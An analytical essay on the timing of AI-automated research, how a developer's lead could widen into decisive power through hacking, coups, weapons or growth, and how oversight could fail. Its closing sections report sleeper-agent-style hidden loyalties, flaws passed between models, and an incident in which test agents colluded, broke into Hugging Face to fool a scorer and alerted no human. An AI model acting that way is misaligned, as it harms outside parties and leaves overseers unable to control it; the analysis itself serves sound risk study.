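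A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a serious possibility, and forecasts of 2028 or 2029 are at least as defensible. Much later forecasts now depend on a specific obstacle stopping a trend already under way. The length of the transition is more uncertain than its start, because nobody has yet observed AI doing research without people.

### Observations that would separate the forecasts in 2027

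Anthropic's capability index offers the earliest test of whether the gains are compounding. If the doubling of its pace to about 29 points a year was a one-time gain, the index should keep rising by roughly seven points a quarter. If the gains compound as calculated, it should already be rising by about 15 points a quarter. One large new model could cause a misleading jump, so a fair test needs several models and harder benchmarks than the current ones. METR could make the comparison in a second assessment in spring 2027, provided Anthropic allowed it to publish the result.

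One test of the July and September 2027 dates is whether models develop research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments and research directions to pursue. The August update cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing experiments on tasks with checkable answers. If models reach the same level in open-ended research by summer 2027, the sceptics lose one of their best arguments. The dates are probably wrong if people at the leading companies still choose nearly all the research directions by then.

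The filtered model's median date for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027, so it gives about even odds of a later arrival. Passing that date without one would hardly count against the model, but reaching autumn 2027 without one would.

Forecasts of the transition's length are harder to test in advance. Davidson finds it plausible that a shortage of compute will cap progress at several times today's pace, so the pace could double again in 2027 without refuting that view. A better test would be a company whose AI workforce kept growing while its number of chips grew slowly. If its progress levelled off, compute would probably be the limit, and if progress kept accelerating, a short transition would become much more likely.

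Deliberate delays would make all of these tests harder to interpret. Anthropic has already postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, and the November forecasts assume no substantial slowdown. If more companies postpone their work, a late start to the transition would be weak evidence that the technology was slower than forecast.

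## How a lead of months could become a gap of years

In a fast transition, one leading company pulls away from the others only if it speeds up first, and how far ahead it gets depends on how soon they follow. If every leading company sped up on the same day, they would stay as close in ability as they were before.

### Four months at ten times the old pace

Suppose two developers are four months apart. The leader automates its research and starts to progress at ten times the old pace, while the follower continues at the old pace. After four months, the follower reaches the point where the leader automated. The leader has meanwhile made 40 months of old-pace progress, so the gap has grown from four months to more than three years.

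In calendar time, though, the follower is only four months behind. If it now automates too and takes the same path, it will reach the leader's current level in another four months. The gap at any moment is the progress the leader has made in the past four months. It stays at 40 months if the leader's pace is constant, and widens if the leader is still accelerating.

Other assumptions give very different results. In this table, the gaps are in months of old-pace progress.

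| After automating its research | Gap when the follower automates | Gap four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer runs at ten times the old pace | 40 | 40 |
| Each runs at twice the old pace | 8 | 8 |
| Each runs at ten times for four months, then at twenty | 40 | 80 |
| The leader runs at ten times, but the follower lacks the chips to speed up | 40 | 76 |
| The leader runs at ten times, and the follower has enough chips for twenty | 40 | 0 |
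| Each runs at ten times for two months, then returns to the old pace | 22 | 4 |

METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, so a twofold pace is closest to the present evidence. At that pace, a four-month lead becomes an eight-month gap, which is uncomfortable for the follower but hardly decisive. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* considers cases in which automated researchers raise yearly efficiency gains tenfold, twofold or by only 20 percent, and describes the tenfold case as unlikely. If overall progress sped up by 20 percent, a four-month lead would become a gap of 4.8 months.

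A plateau shortens the leader's advantage but doesn't prevent it. In the example, the leader is 22 months ahead for two months, and the follower then takes two more months to return to its original distance behind. Whether that matters depends on what the leader can do with the advantage in that time.

### The length of takeoff and the usual lag

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the length of takeoff with the usual gap between competing projects, which varies widely. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States, but the first American satellite reached orbit only four months after Sputnik. If takeoff lasts days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts, while if it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together. Bostrom thought a takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome, and most current forecasts fall in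 that range.

Ord lists a winner-take-all outcome among the dangers of recursive self-improvement, because the process would widen the gap in capability between the leading system and a rival a few months behind. The gap would widen if the leader sped up first, but the rival could still reach the same capability a few months later. To take everything, the leader would have to use its advantage before then or extend its lead in calendar time as well.

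### How a leader could extend its lead

If a company sells access to its best model, its rivals can use that model to speed up their own research. Suppose the leader in the first example had sold access, and the follower could then work at five times its old pace. The follower would reach the automation point in 24 days instead of four months, and the gap would be eight months instead of 40. Keeping the model internal also prevents rivals from training their own models on its outputs.

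Some of this is already happening, though mainly for other reasons. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees doubt that anyone can release these models safely, and staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. A company that withheld a model purely out of caution would still have a tool that its rivals lacked, and those rivals might not know how far behind they were.

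However, a company that withholds a model may fall behind later because it gives up sales, and revenue pays for chips and data, as Cunningham and colleagues describe. It also gives up what it could learn from customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models could gain an advantage by training directly on user feedback. A leader might avoid some of these losses by selling a weaker model, or by selling finished products without giving customers unrestricted use of the model behind them.

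The leader also has to divide its chips between customers and research. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply, so moving chips to research probably means turning away paying customers. Still, a company that used 20 percent of its inference compute for research could quadruple its AI workforce almost overnight by raising that share to 80 percent. Few investors would want this permanently, but a company that expected to gain years on its rivals might well do it for a few months.

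Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that companies with more compute can run more of the best AIs on their own research. This could widen the gap in capability even if the ratio of compute between companies stayed the same. In April, Epoch AI judged the gains from this to be perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing. METR's later result suggests that they have since become substantial at Anthropic.

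Keeping methods secret could also become easier. Thousands of people now know parts of how a frontier model works, and any of them can change jobs. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer people would need to know the details, and the systems can't leave to work for a competitor.

### How rivals could catch up

So far, AI companies have not kept their advances secret for long. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, says the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A leading company pulls ahead with an advance, then the others work out what it did and catch up. The firm says "nothing stays secret forever", especially when rivals can learn from a model's outputs.

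Epoch AI gives examples of how long it takes to reproduce a leading AI system. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Knowing that something is possible helps a good deal, because a company then knows where to put its effort.

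Copying still requires a new training run. Even a rival that understood every innovation on the day a model came out might need three months to train its own version. A leader moving at ten times the old pace would make 30 months of progress in that time.

Training on a stronger model's outputs, often called distillation, is a cheaper way to catch up. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to other models.

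How much ability distillation transfers depends on the size of the model being trained. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent after training on R1's outputs, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, though probably not ten. The follower's model may also do well on benchmarks but worse elsewhere. A follower can't distill a model that the leader keeps to itself.

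Staff who change employers can take ideas to the leader as well as to a follower. Epoch AI reports that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The companies with the most money and chips will probably attract more people than they lose.

Theft would be faster than any of these. A thief who copied the leader's weights would have the finished model without a training run, which would remove most of the gap immediately. To keep up afterwards, the thief would need enough chips to run the model as a research workforce, and would have to work out training methods that the weights don't reveal. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run partly to improve the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, the company's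 chief executive.

A rival with more chips could even overtake the leader. In the table's example, a follower that can run at twenty times the old pace closes a 40-month gap in four months. Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. Few followers could do this, though. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Another large American company is the most likely to overtake an American leader this way.

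### Hanson's argument that innovations leak

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, doubted that any single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. He argued that powerful systems, like whole economies, depend on a very large number of innovations, most of them small. No single project makes more than a small share of these, and most of them leak to others. A project that kept to itself would therefore lose access to everyone else's innovations and tend to fall behind those who shared.

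Up to now, the leading AI companies have all used ideas from one another and from academics, and no developer has kept a major advance to itself for long. This is a good reason to doubt that a small team with one brilliant insight could leave everyone else behind.

But automation could change both facts that Hanson relies on. If five developers of equal size each produce a fifth of all innovations, and one starts to innovate ten times as fast while the others keep their pace, its share rises to 71 percent. It would then lose much less by cutting itself off from the others. If it innovated only twice as fast, its share would be a third, and Hanson's argument would still apply.

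Leaks also have to keep up with the pace of research. If an innovation takes six months to reach rivals, they are missing the leader's last six months of innovations. If the leader worked ten times as fast and leaks took just as long, they would be missing 60 months' worth at today's pace. Rivals could use their own AI to work out the leader's methods faster, and if copying also became ten times as fast, the gap would stay at six months' worth. That seems possible for code and ideas, but much harder for anything that requires a long training run.

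### How close developers are in 2026

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, show how quickly abilities spread now. Epoch AI found in May that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Different companies advance the frontier in jumps, so a short lag can mean a large gap in ability.

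In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public proprietary model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

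The lag seems to be longer for some dangerous abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested models on short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a similar cyber result from October for the newer GLM-5.3.

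| Measurement | What the test covers | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

The cyber gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for most of 2025. But AISI cautions that this narrowing doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

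The leading companies are even closer to one another. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports October scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis that are consistent with this. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 58, followed by the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55. Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53.

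All of these scores come from models that outsiders can use. If the leader's best internal model is three months ahead of its public one, an open-weight developer with no stronger unreleased model is six months behind instead of three. The gap between the American leaders may not change much, since Mills reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have far stronger unreleased models. Outsiders can't check whether one company's hidden lead is larger than the other's.

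Average lags may also understate the lead a developer would have just after automating research. If SemiAnalysis is right about the cycles, the gap is widest just after a new kind of advance, and automated research would be one. DeepSeek-R1, one of the first open-weight reasoning models, was 130 days behind in Raschka's data. If only one developer had automated research for 130 days, and it made progress ten times faster, that developer would make about three and a half years of progress at the old pace.

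Amodei calls even a six-week delay very substantial in such a close race. Anthropic's delay applies only to pretraining, so the company loses less than six weeks of progress overall. Research now moves at twice its old pace, so a company that stopped all its research for six weeks would lose progress that used to take nearly three months. At ten times the old pace, it would lose progress that used to take about 14 months. The faster the leader moves, the more progress it loses during a pause of a given length, even if its rivals are no closer behind.

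## Turning better AI into decisive power

A developer whose AI was years ahead of everyone else's would still need a way to turn that lead into power. An actor has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other areas is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*).

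Commercial success falls far short of decisive power. A company could sell nearly all the world's AI and still depend on courts to enforce its contracts and on a government that could tax it, regulate it or break it up. Even a monopoly on a powerful weapon may not be enough. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union brought most of eastern Europe under communist rule in those years. The American stockpile was small at first, and American leaders did not want another world war.

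Who holds the lead also matters. A company has the models but no army, while a state has an army but faces other states that have them too, some with nuclear weapons. A faction, such as a few executives or a head of state with some loyal officials, could use the company's AI to take over the state and would then control both the AI and the army.

| Route to power | What software can do alone | What it has to wait for |
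|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Find flaws, break in, steal, disrupt | Access to isolated systems, and forces to hold what an attack has weakened |
| Seizing a state from within | Plan, hide loyalties in other AI systems, take over automated forces | Armies and ministries that already rely on AI |
| New weapons | Design, simulate, improve weapons already in service | Materials, tests, factories |
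| Economic growth | Plan and direct the work | Robots, mines, factories, power stations |
| Persuasion | Advise, and tailor arguments to one person | Human agreement |

### Cyber operations

Hacking needs the least physical preparation, and the evidence for it is the strongest. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps and left no deliberate way in.

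GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model's safeguards were switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing safeguards matter little here, because a developer can run its own model without them, but the lack of a security team matters more. All 12 runs also attacked the same network, so they are good evidence of the model's reliability against Zero Energy but much weaker evidence about other targets.

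Real systems have been harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on actual software and hardware, where GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI nevertheless rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, its rating for models that can either exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability, while Irregular's results are some reason to doubt that GPT-6 Astra has the first.

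Breaking into a network also falls far short of controlling a country. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyber weapons have almost always been tactical, with few broad or lasting effects. Attackers could not confidently predict what their operations would do, had to work around complex secrecy rules, and had too few experts to mount sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer expects AI to ease mainly the shortage of experts, and thinks this alone will significantly expand what cyber operations can achieve.

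Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine illustrates how the need for labour used to limit cyberattacks. They played a fairly modest role, though many experts had expected them to be decisive. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, explains that a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, an attacker could try 1,000 networks as difficult as Zero Energy for $168,000, and with enough chips could try them all at once. The attacker still wouldn't know how long a power grid would stay down, or whether the victim would give in or retaliate with missiles.

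Defenders have AI too. In November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will come from whatever humans can still add, such as insiders. The US National Academies expect AI to raise the risks in the near term but think it can strengthen security in the long run (Galvin, 2026, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*).

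A window of months falls in the near term, though, and for now attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. Dave Chismon of the NCSC makes this argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker's program, he says, gets a clear signal when an exploit works, while a defender's program works on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive step. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, though none exploited a new kind of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

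At today's pace of AI progress, a national lead in hacking would not last long. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says most assessments hold that China either has comparable models already or will have them in slightly less than a year. But a developer that made several years of progress in six months would have far better tools than any defender, and it could use them within days. Rival AI projects might be the most useful targets, since stealing their models or sabotaging their training runs could make the developer's lead last longer. Cyberattacks alone seem much less likely to let the developer rule a country whose army could still fight.

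### Seizing a state from within

A small group could seize power without defeating the army if the army obeyed its orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy, and workers to turn up. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, each with a 90 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 12 percent. Real officers watch one another, so a coup can collapse or succeed suddenly, but the plotters still need many people to go along.

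Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove this check.

- AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be loyal to one leader. For example, a government in a crisis might rush out military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties. A chief executive could tell the company's AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors and eventually to military systems.
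- A few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

Recursive self-improvement makes secret loyalties easier to create and harder to detect. If AI does the research, fewer employees could notice a hidden loyalty and report it. Inspectors would also have to find it using AI older than the system they were checking. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goal until they can act on it, though these are demonstrations and far from a plot that could survive military testing.

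All three risks require AI well beyond what existed when the report came out in April 2025, and the first two also require armies or ministries that already depend on AI. Replacing soldiers with robots would take years of procurement and production, but that work could be finished before the window opens. A faction could then seize power in days, because successful coups have sometimes needed only a few battalions, as long as other forces did not intervene.

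The timing also depends on the kind of takeover. In *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson distinguishes three kinds. A coup that subverts the existing military could be quick once that military is automated. A private group that builds its own armed force needs factories, which others may notice. An elected leader who uses AI to dismantle checks and balances needs no new weapons but has to get past courts, legislatures and elections, which usually takes longer than a few months.

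Several things could stop such a plot. A military that buys AI from several suppliers is less exposed if one supplier's systems are secretly loyal to the plotters. AI systems could refuse illegal orders, as some officers would, and governments could cap how many military systems any one person may direct. Forethought thinks measures like these could make the risk very low, provided they are in place before AI can help much with a coup. A leader who already has the best AI could use its advice to persuade others to drop these safeguards one at a time.

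Wider access to AI makes it harder for one group to monopolize it, but also spreads the ability to hack. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as this ability spreads, fewer people are needed to cause disruption at an opportune moment. This is a good reason to expect more coup attempts but a weaker reason to expect successful ones, since a group that can shut down a ministry's computers still needs people to obey its orders afterwards.

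A successful coup would make the faction dominant in one country. To dominate the world, the faction would still need that country to overpower or outgrow the others.

### Weapons and nuclear deterrence

Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Cyberspace is the easiest case because a new cyber weapon is finished once the code works, while most other weapons also need materials, tests and mass production.

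The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had some of the best physicists in the world, but most of its money went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium. Its scientists were confident enough in the theory behind the simpler uranium bomb to use it without a full test, but they tested the more complicated plutonium design first. Both bombs had to wait for material. A modern AI workforce might need even fewer tests, but it would still have to wait for its factories.

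Weapons that already exist are an exception, because a state could improve the navigation or targeting of thousands of drones with a software update. Small drones are also quick to redesign and produce. Better drones could win a conventional war against a much weaker opponent within the window. Robot soldiers would take longer. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs about $18 an hour to run and could fall below $1, but that reduction depends on a large increase in production and on robots that can do the work.

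Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to military dominance. A leader with better drones, planes and hackers still could not dictate terms to a country that could destroy its cities. The leader would first have to find and stop nearly every warhead. Suppose the rival could fire 200 warheads in retaliation, and the leader has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. On average two would get through, and if the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all 200 is only about 13 percent. At 99.9 percent per warhead, that chance rises to 82 percent, which leaves almost a one-in-five risk of losing at least one city.

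However, the outcomes may not be independent. One successful attack on a command system could stop many missiles from launching, and one method of tracking submarines could expose a whole fleet. AI could help with both, and some of that work is software, such as finding faint signals in data from existing sensors. Most of the remaining work is physical. Covering an ocean takes new sensors, missile defence takes interceptors, and nuclear command systems are separate from the internet. The leader also couldn't rehearse the attack against the real target, which would make its effects hard to predict, a problem Sulmeyer describes. A rival that saw its deterrent weakening might also act before losing it.

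A few months therefore look too short for one nuclear power to disarm another, unless AI finds a shared weakness that nobody knows about today. Outsiders could hardly rule out such a weakness, but a leader would have to be very sure of it before acting on it. Deterrence does not protect against a coup, however, because a faction that takes over a nuclear state also gets its arsenal, and nobody can threaten to bomb the plotters without threatening the country they have seized.

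### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could also become dominant without attacking anyone. If its economy became many times larger than all others combined, it could eventually buy or build whatever it needed. Forethought points out that it could do this without breaking any international norm. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) makes the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and says that the Trump administration is laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI.

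Gaining decisive power would take an industrial explosion as well as better software. AI systems would direct robots to build factories that produce more robots, so output could grow without waiting for more human workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses this separately from the acceleration in AI and in technology generally. Even a robot industry that doubled in size every six months, which would be extraordinary, would double only once in a six-month window.

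Over a longer period, the outcome depends on whether growth keeps speeding up. Two countries that grow at the same constant rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth accelerates, the one that started first pulls further ahead. Forethought concludes that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99 percent of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to do so.

A short lead would give decisive power only if growth became fast enough. Suppose the leader and the rest of the world start out the same size and follow the same growth path, with the leader six months ahead. At any moment, the leader is larger than the rest of the world by the factor it has grown in the past six months.

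| Time in which both economies double | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|
| 24 years (about today's pace) | just over 50 percent |
| 1 year | 59 percent |
| 3 months | 80 percent |
| 1 month | 98 percent |

To reach 99 percent, output would have to double about every four weeks. The United States would have to grow somewhat faster than that, since it starts with only about a quarter of world output. Living things can double that fast, but it is far from clear that mines, steelworks and chip factories could. A longer lead would help, and so would slowing the rest of the world, for instance by refusing to export AI and robots. Refusing would be very costly and is the opposite of the White House's stated plan, which is to establish dominance through technology exports.

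A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks much less would be enough. They argue that even a small nation could do it with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. They reason that spying and leaks happen at an ordinary human pace, too slowly to help followers catch up. But these conditions are demanding, because other countries would have to watch one nation's output multiply without using force or cutting off its raw materials, and a small nation would depend on those materials the most.

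AI software may also reach the limit of what existing chips allow while the robot factories are still under construction. Followers could then reach a similar level within months and begin their own industrial expansion. A follower with a larger manufacturing base, such as China, might grow faster than the original leader.

This is close to one of two views described in a RAND report on early leads in artificial general intelligence, which is that rivals invest and imitate until the lead erodes, as has happened with earlier technologies. The other view is that a leader could entrench itself permanently. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which models a leader and a follower, partly supports the second view. A follower that matches the leader's AI may still lack the data centres and widespread business use, so an economic advantage could last without any intelligence explosion. Because this would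 happen over years, it is a reason to worry about a lasting imbalance but doesn't support the argument for a short window.

### Persuading the people who decide

Persuasion doesn't require building factories, though the people targeted still have to agree. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with privileged or secret access to frontier systems could threaten existing institutions through targeted persuasion of key decision-makers. An AI system could read everything each cabinet minister had said in public, work out what they feared, and draft a different argument for each one.

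A leading developer might gain more power by giving advice. Officials who relied on its AI for briefings and forecasts would have little reason to distrust a system that was usually right, and they would struggle to spot a slight bias in a few important answers. The developer could gain influence this way well before anyone thought of it as a contest for power.

Chan and colleagues don't measure how well any of this works, and there are reasons to expect persuasion to lag behind hacking. A model can practise an exploit thousands of times an hour, with a program scoring each attempt. It can practise persuasion on ordinary users, but not on cabinet ministers deciding whether to give up power. The narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues expect might therefore not extend to persuasion. Decision-makers also tend to be suspicious of anyone who asks for more power, and they have rivals,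 lawyers and AI advisers from other companies.

Persuading people to do nothing is easier than persuading them to act. If a government was already unsure whether to intervene in its leading AI company, a good argument for waiting might be enough to delay it another three months, which could be half of the window.

### What the holder still depends on

A general objection to all of these routes is that power rests on territory, armies, industry and alliances, and a data centre provides none of them. An AI company looks especially weak. The most advanced AI chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, which use lithography machines from a single Dutch company. Its electricity usually comes from a public grid. The police could arrest its executives, and the government could take over its buildings in an afternoon. Any new technology the company designed would also have to wait for experiments,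 suppliers and regulators.

A state is in a stronger position, but it also depends on others. The United States cannot make leading chips without foreign equipment, and allies that feared domination could withhold that equipment or turn to one another. They would also have some AI of their own. As long as new AI abilities keep spreading within months, no state would have the best tools to itself for long.

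This is a strong case against domination by a company acting alone. It is weaker against a state with a leading AI company, because losing some of these dependencies would hurt the state too slowly. Installed chips keep working for years, so an embargo on new ones would do little to a leader that planned to gain decisive power within six months. Opposing alliances also take time to organise, and some potential members might prefer to join the side that was ahead.

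A government can stop a company immediately by cutting off its electricity or sending in the police, but it may not want to. Shutting down the leading developer would give up the country's advantage over foreign rivals. The government might instead work with the company or take control of it. Together they would have an army, an arsenal and the best AI, and the main check on them would be the people inside both organisations.

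Those people are the reason a faction is more dangerous than a company acting alone. They can refuse orders, talk to the press or go to the courts, and a faction succeeds to the extent that it no longer needs them. A few months are probably too short to replace them if armies and ministries still consist mostly of humans when the window opens, but could be plenty if AI systems from one supplier already do much of the work.

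Outside checks also depend on information. A government can cut off a company's electricity, but it would need a reason to, and during the window the company's staff may be the only people who know what its best model can do.

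## Loss of control, and defences that come too late

Once AI does most of the research, even those employees may know little about what it is doing. This creates dangers that don't depend on anyone seeking power. People could lose control of the systems they are building, or a harmful ability could spread before anyone has a defence against it.

### Oversight when AI does the research

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. The "oversight gap" is their term for the difference between the oversight research needs and the oversight it gets.

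Automation can widen this gap. AI systems that do research produce more code, experiments and decisions than people do. If progress speeds up, each decision matters more, because the next model improves more on the last. Fewer people take part, and those who remain gradually lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice mistakes.

Some of this is already happening at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues cite company figures showing that the share of R&D work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. Each engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024, so the same total review time leaves an eighth as much time for each line. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

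Testing has fallen behind too. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Claude Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests to measure by February 2026. Anthropic therefore judged the risk mainly from the 16-person staff survey that METR criticised.

Automation can also narrow the gap. AI agents leave logs and written reasoning, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. AI can do some of the reviewing too. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes, and the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. But people wrote much of that code, and Claude may do worse at reviewing code by other copies of Claude, because copies of a model tend to miss the same errors.

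### How a flaw could pass from one model to the next

An AI that does research can help determine what its successor learns by writing training examples, grading practice answers and interpreting experiments. If it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, it could pass those goals on. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all later ones. The result would resemble the secret loyalties that a human plotter might build into a model, except that an AI would have put them there.

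A flaw could also spread without a model intending it. Suppose a model tends to accept answers that look right but are wrong. If it grades its successor's answers during training, the successor learns to produce answers like these, and may grade the next model even more loosely. Anthropic thinks the rare misalignment in today's models could compound in a similar way, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

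How long a flaw lasts depends on how often people find and remove it. Suppose each new model has a 2 percent chance of acquiring a hidden flaw. If nobody removes flaws, the chance that the fiftieth model has one is 64 percent. If checks remove an existing flaw half the time, the chance never rises above about 4 percent. But the checks would work less well if the flaw led models to hide it, or if the AI inspectors had inherited it too. A developer could use older models as inspectors, but in a fast acceleration they would soon be much less capable than the models they were inspecting.

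This account of how such a loop would work is theoretical. No developer has yet had a model build its successor entirely by itself, so nobody knows how often flaws would survive from one model to the next.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way.

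OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for others. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

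METR thinks the agents were most likely trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours, they had found a way to calculate the correct flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they got the flags, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 seemed to be looking mainly for information about the scorer, and about 30 for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

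Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. "Task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. A few refused to take part. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted anyone.

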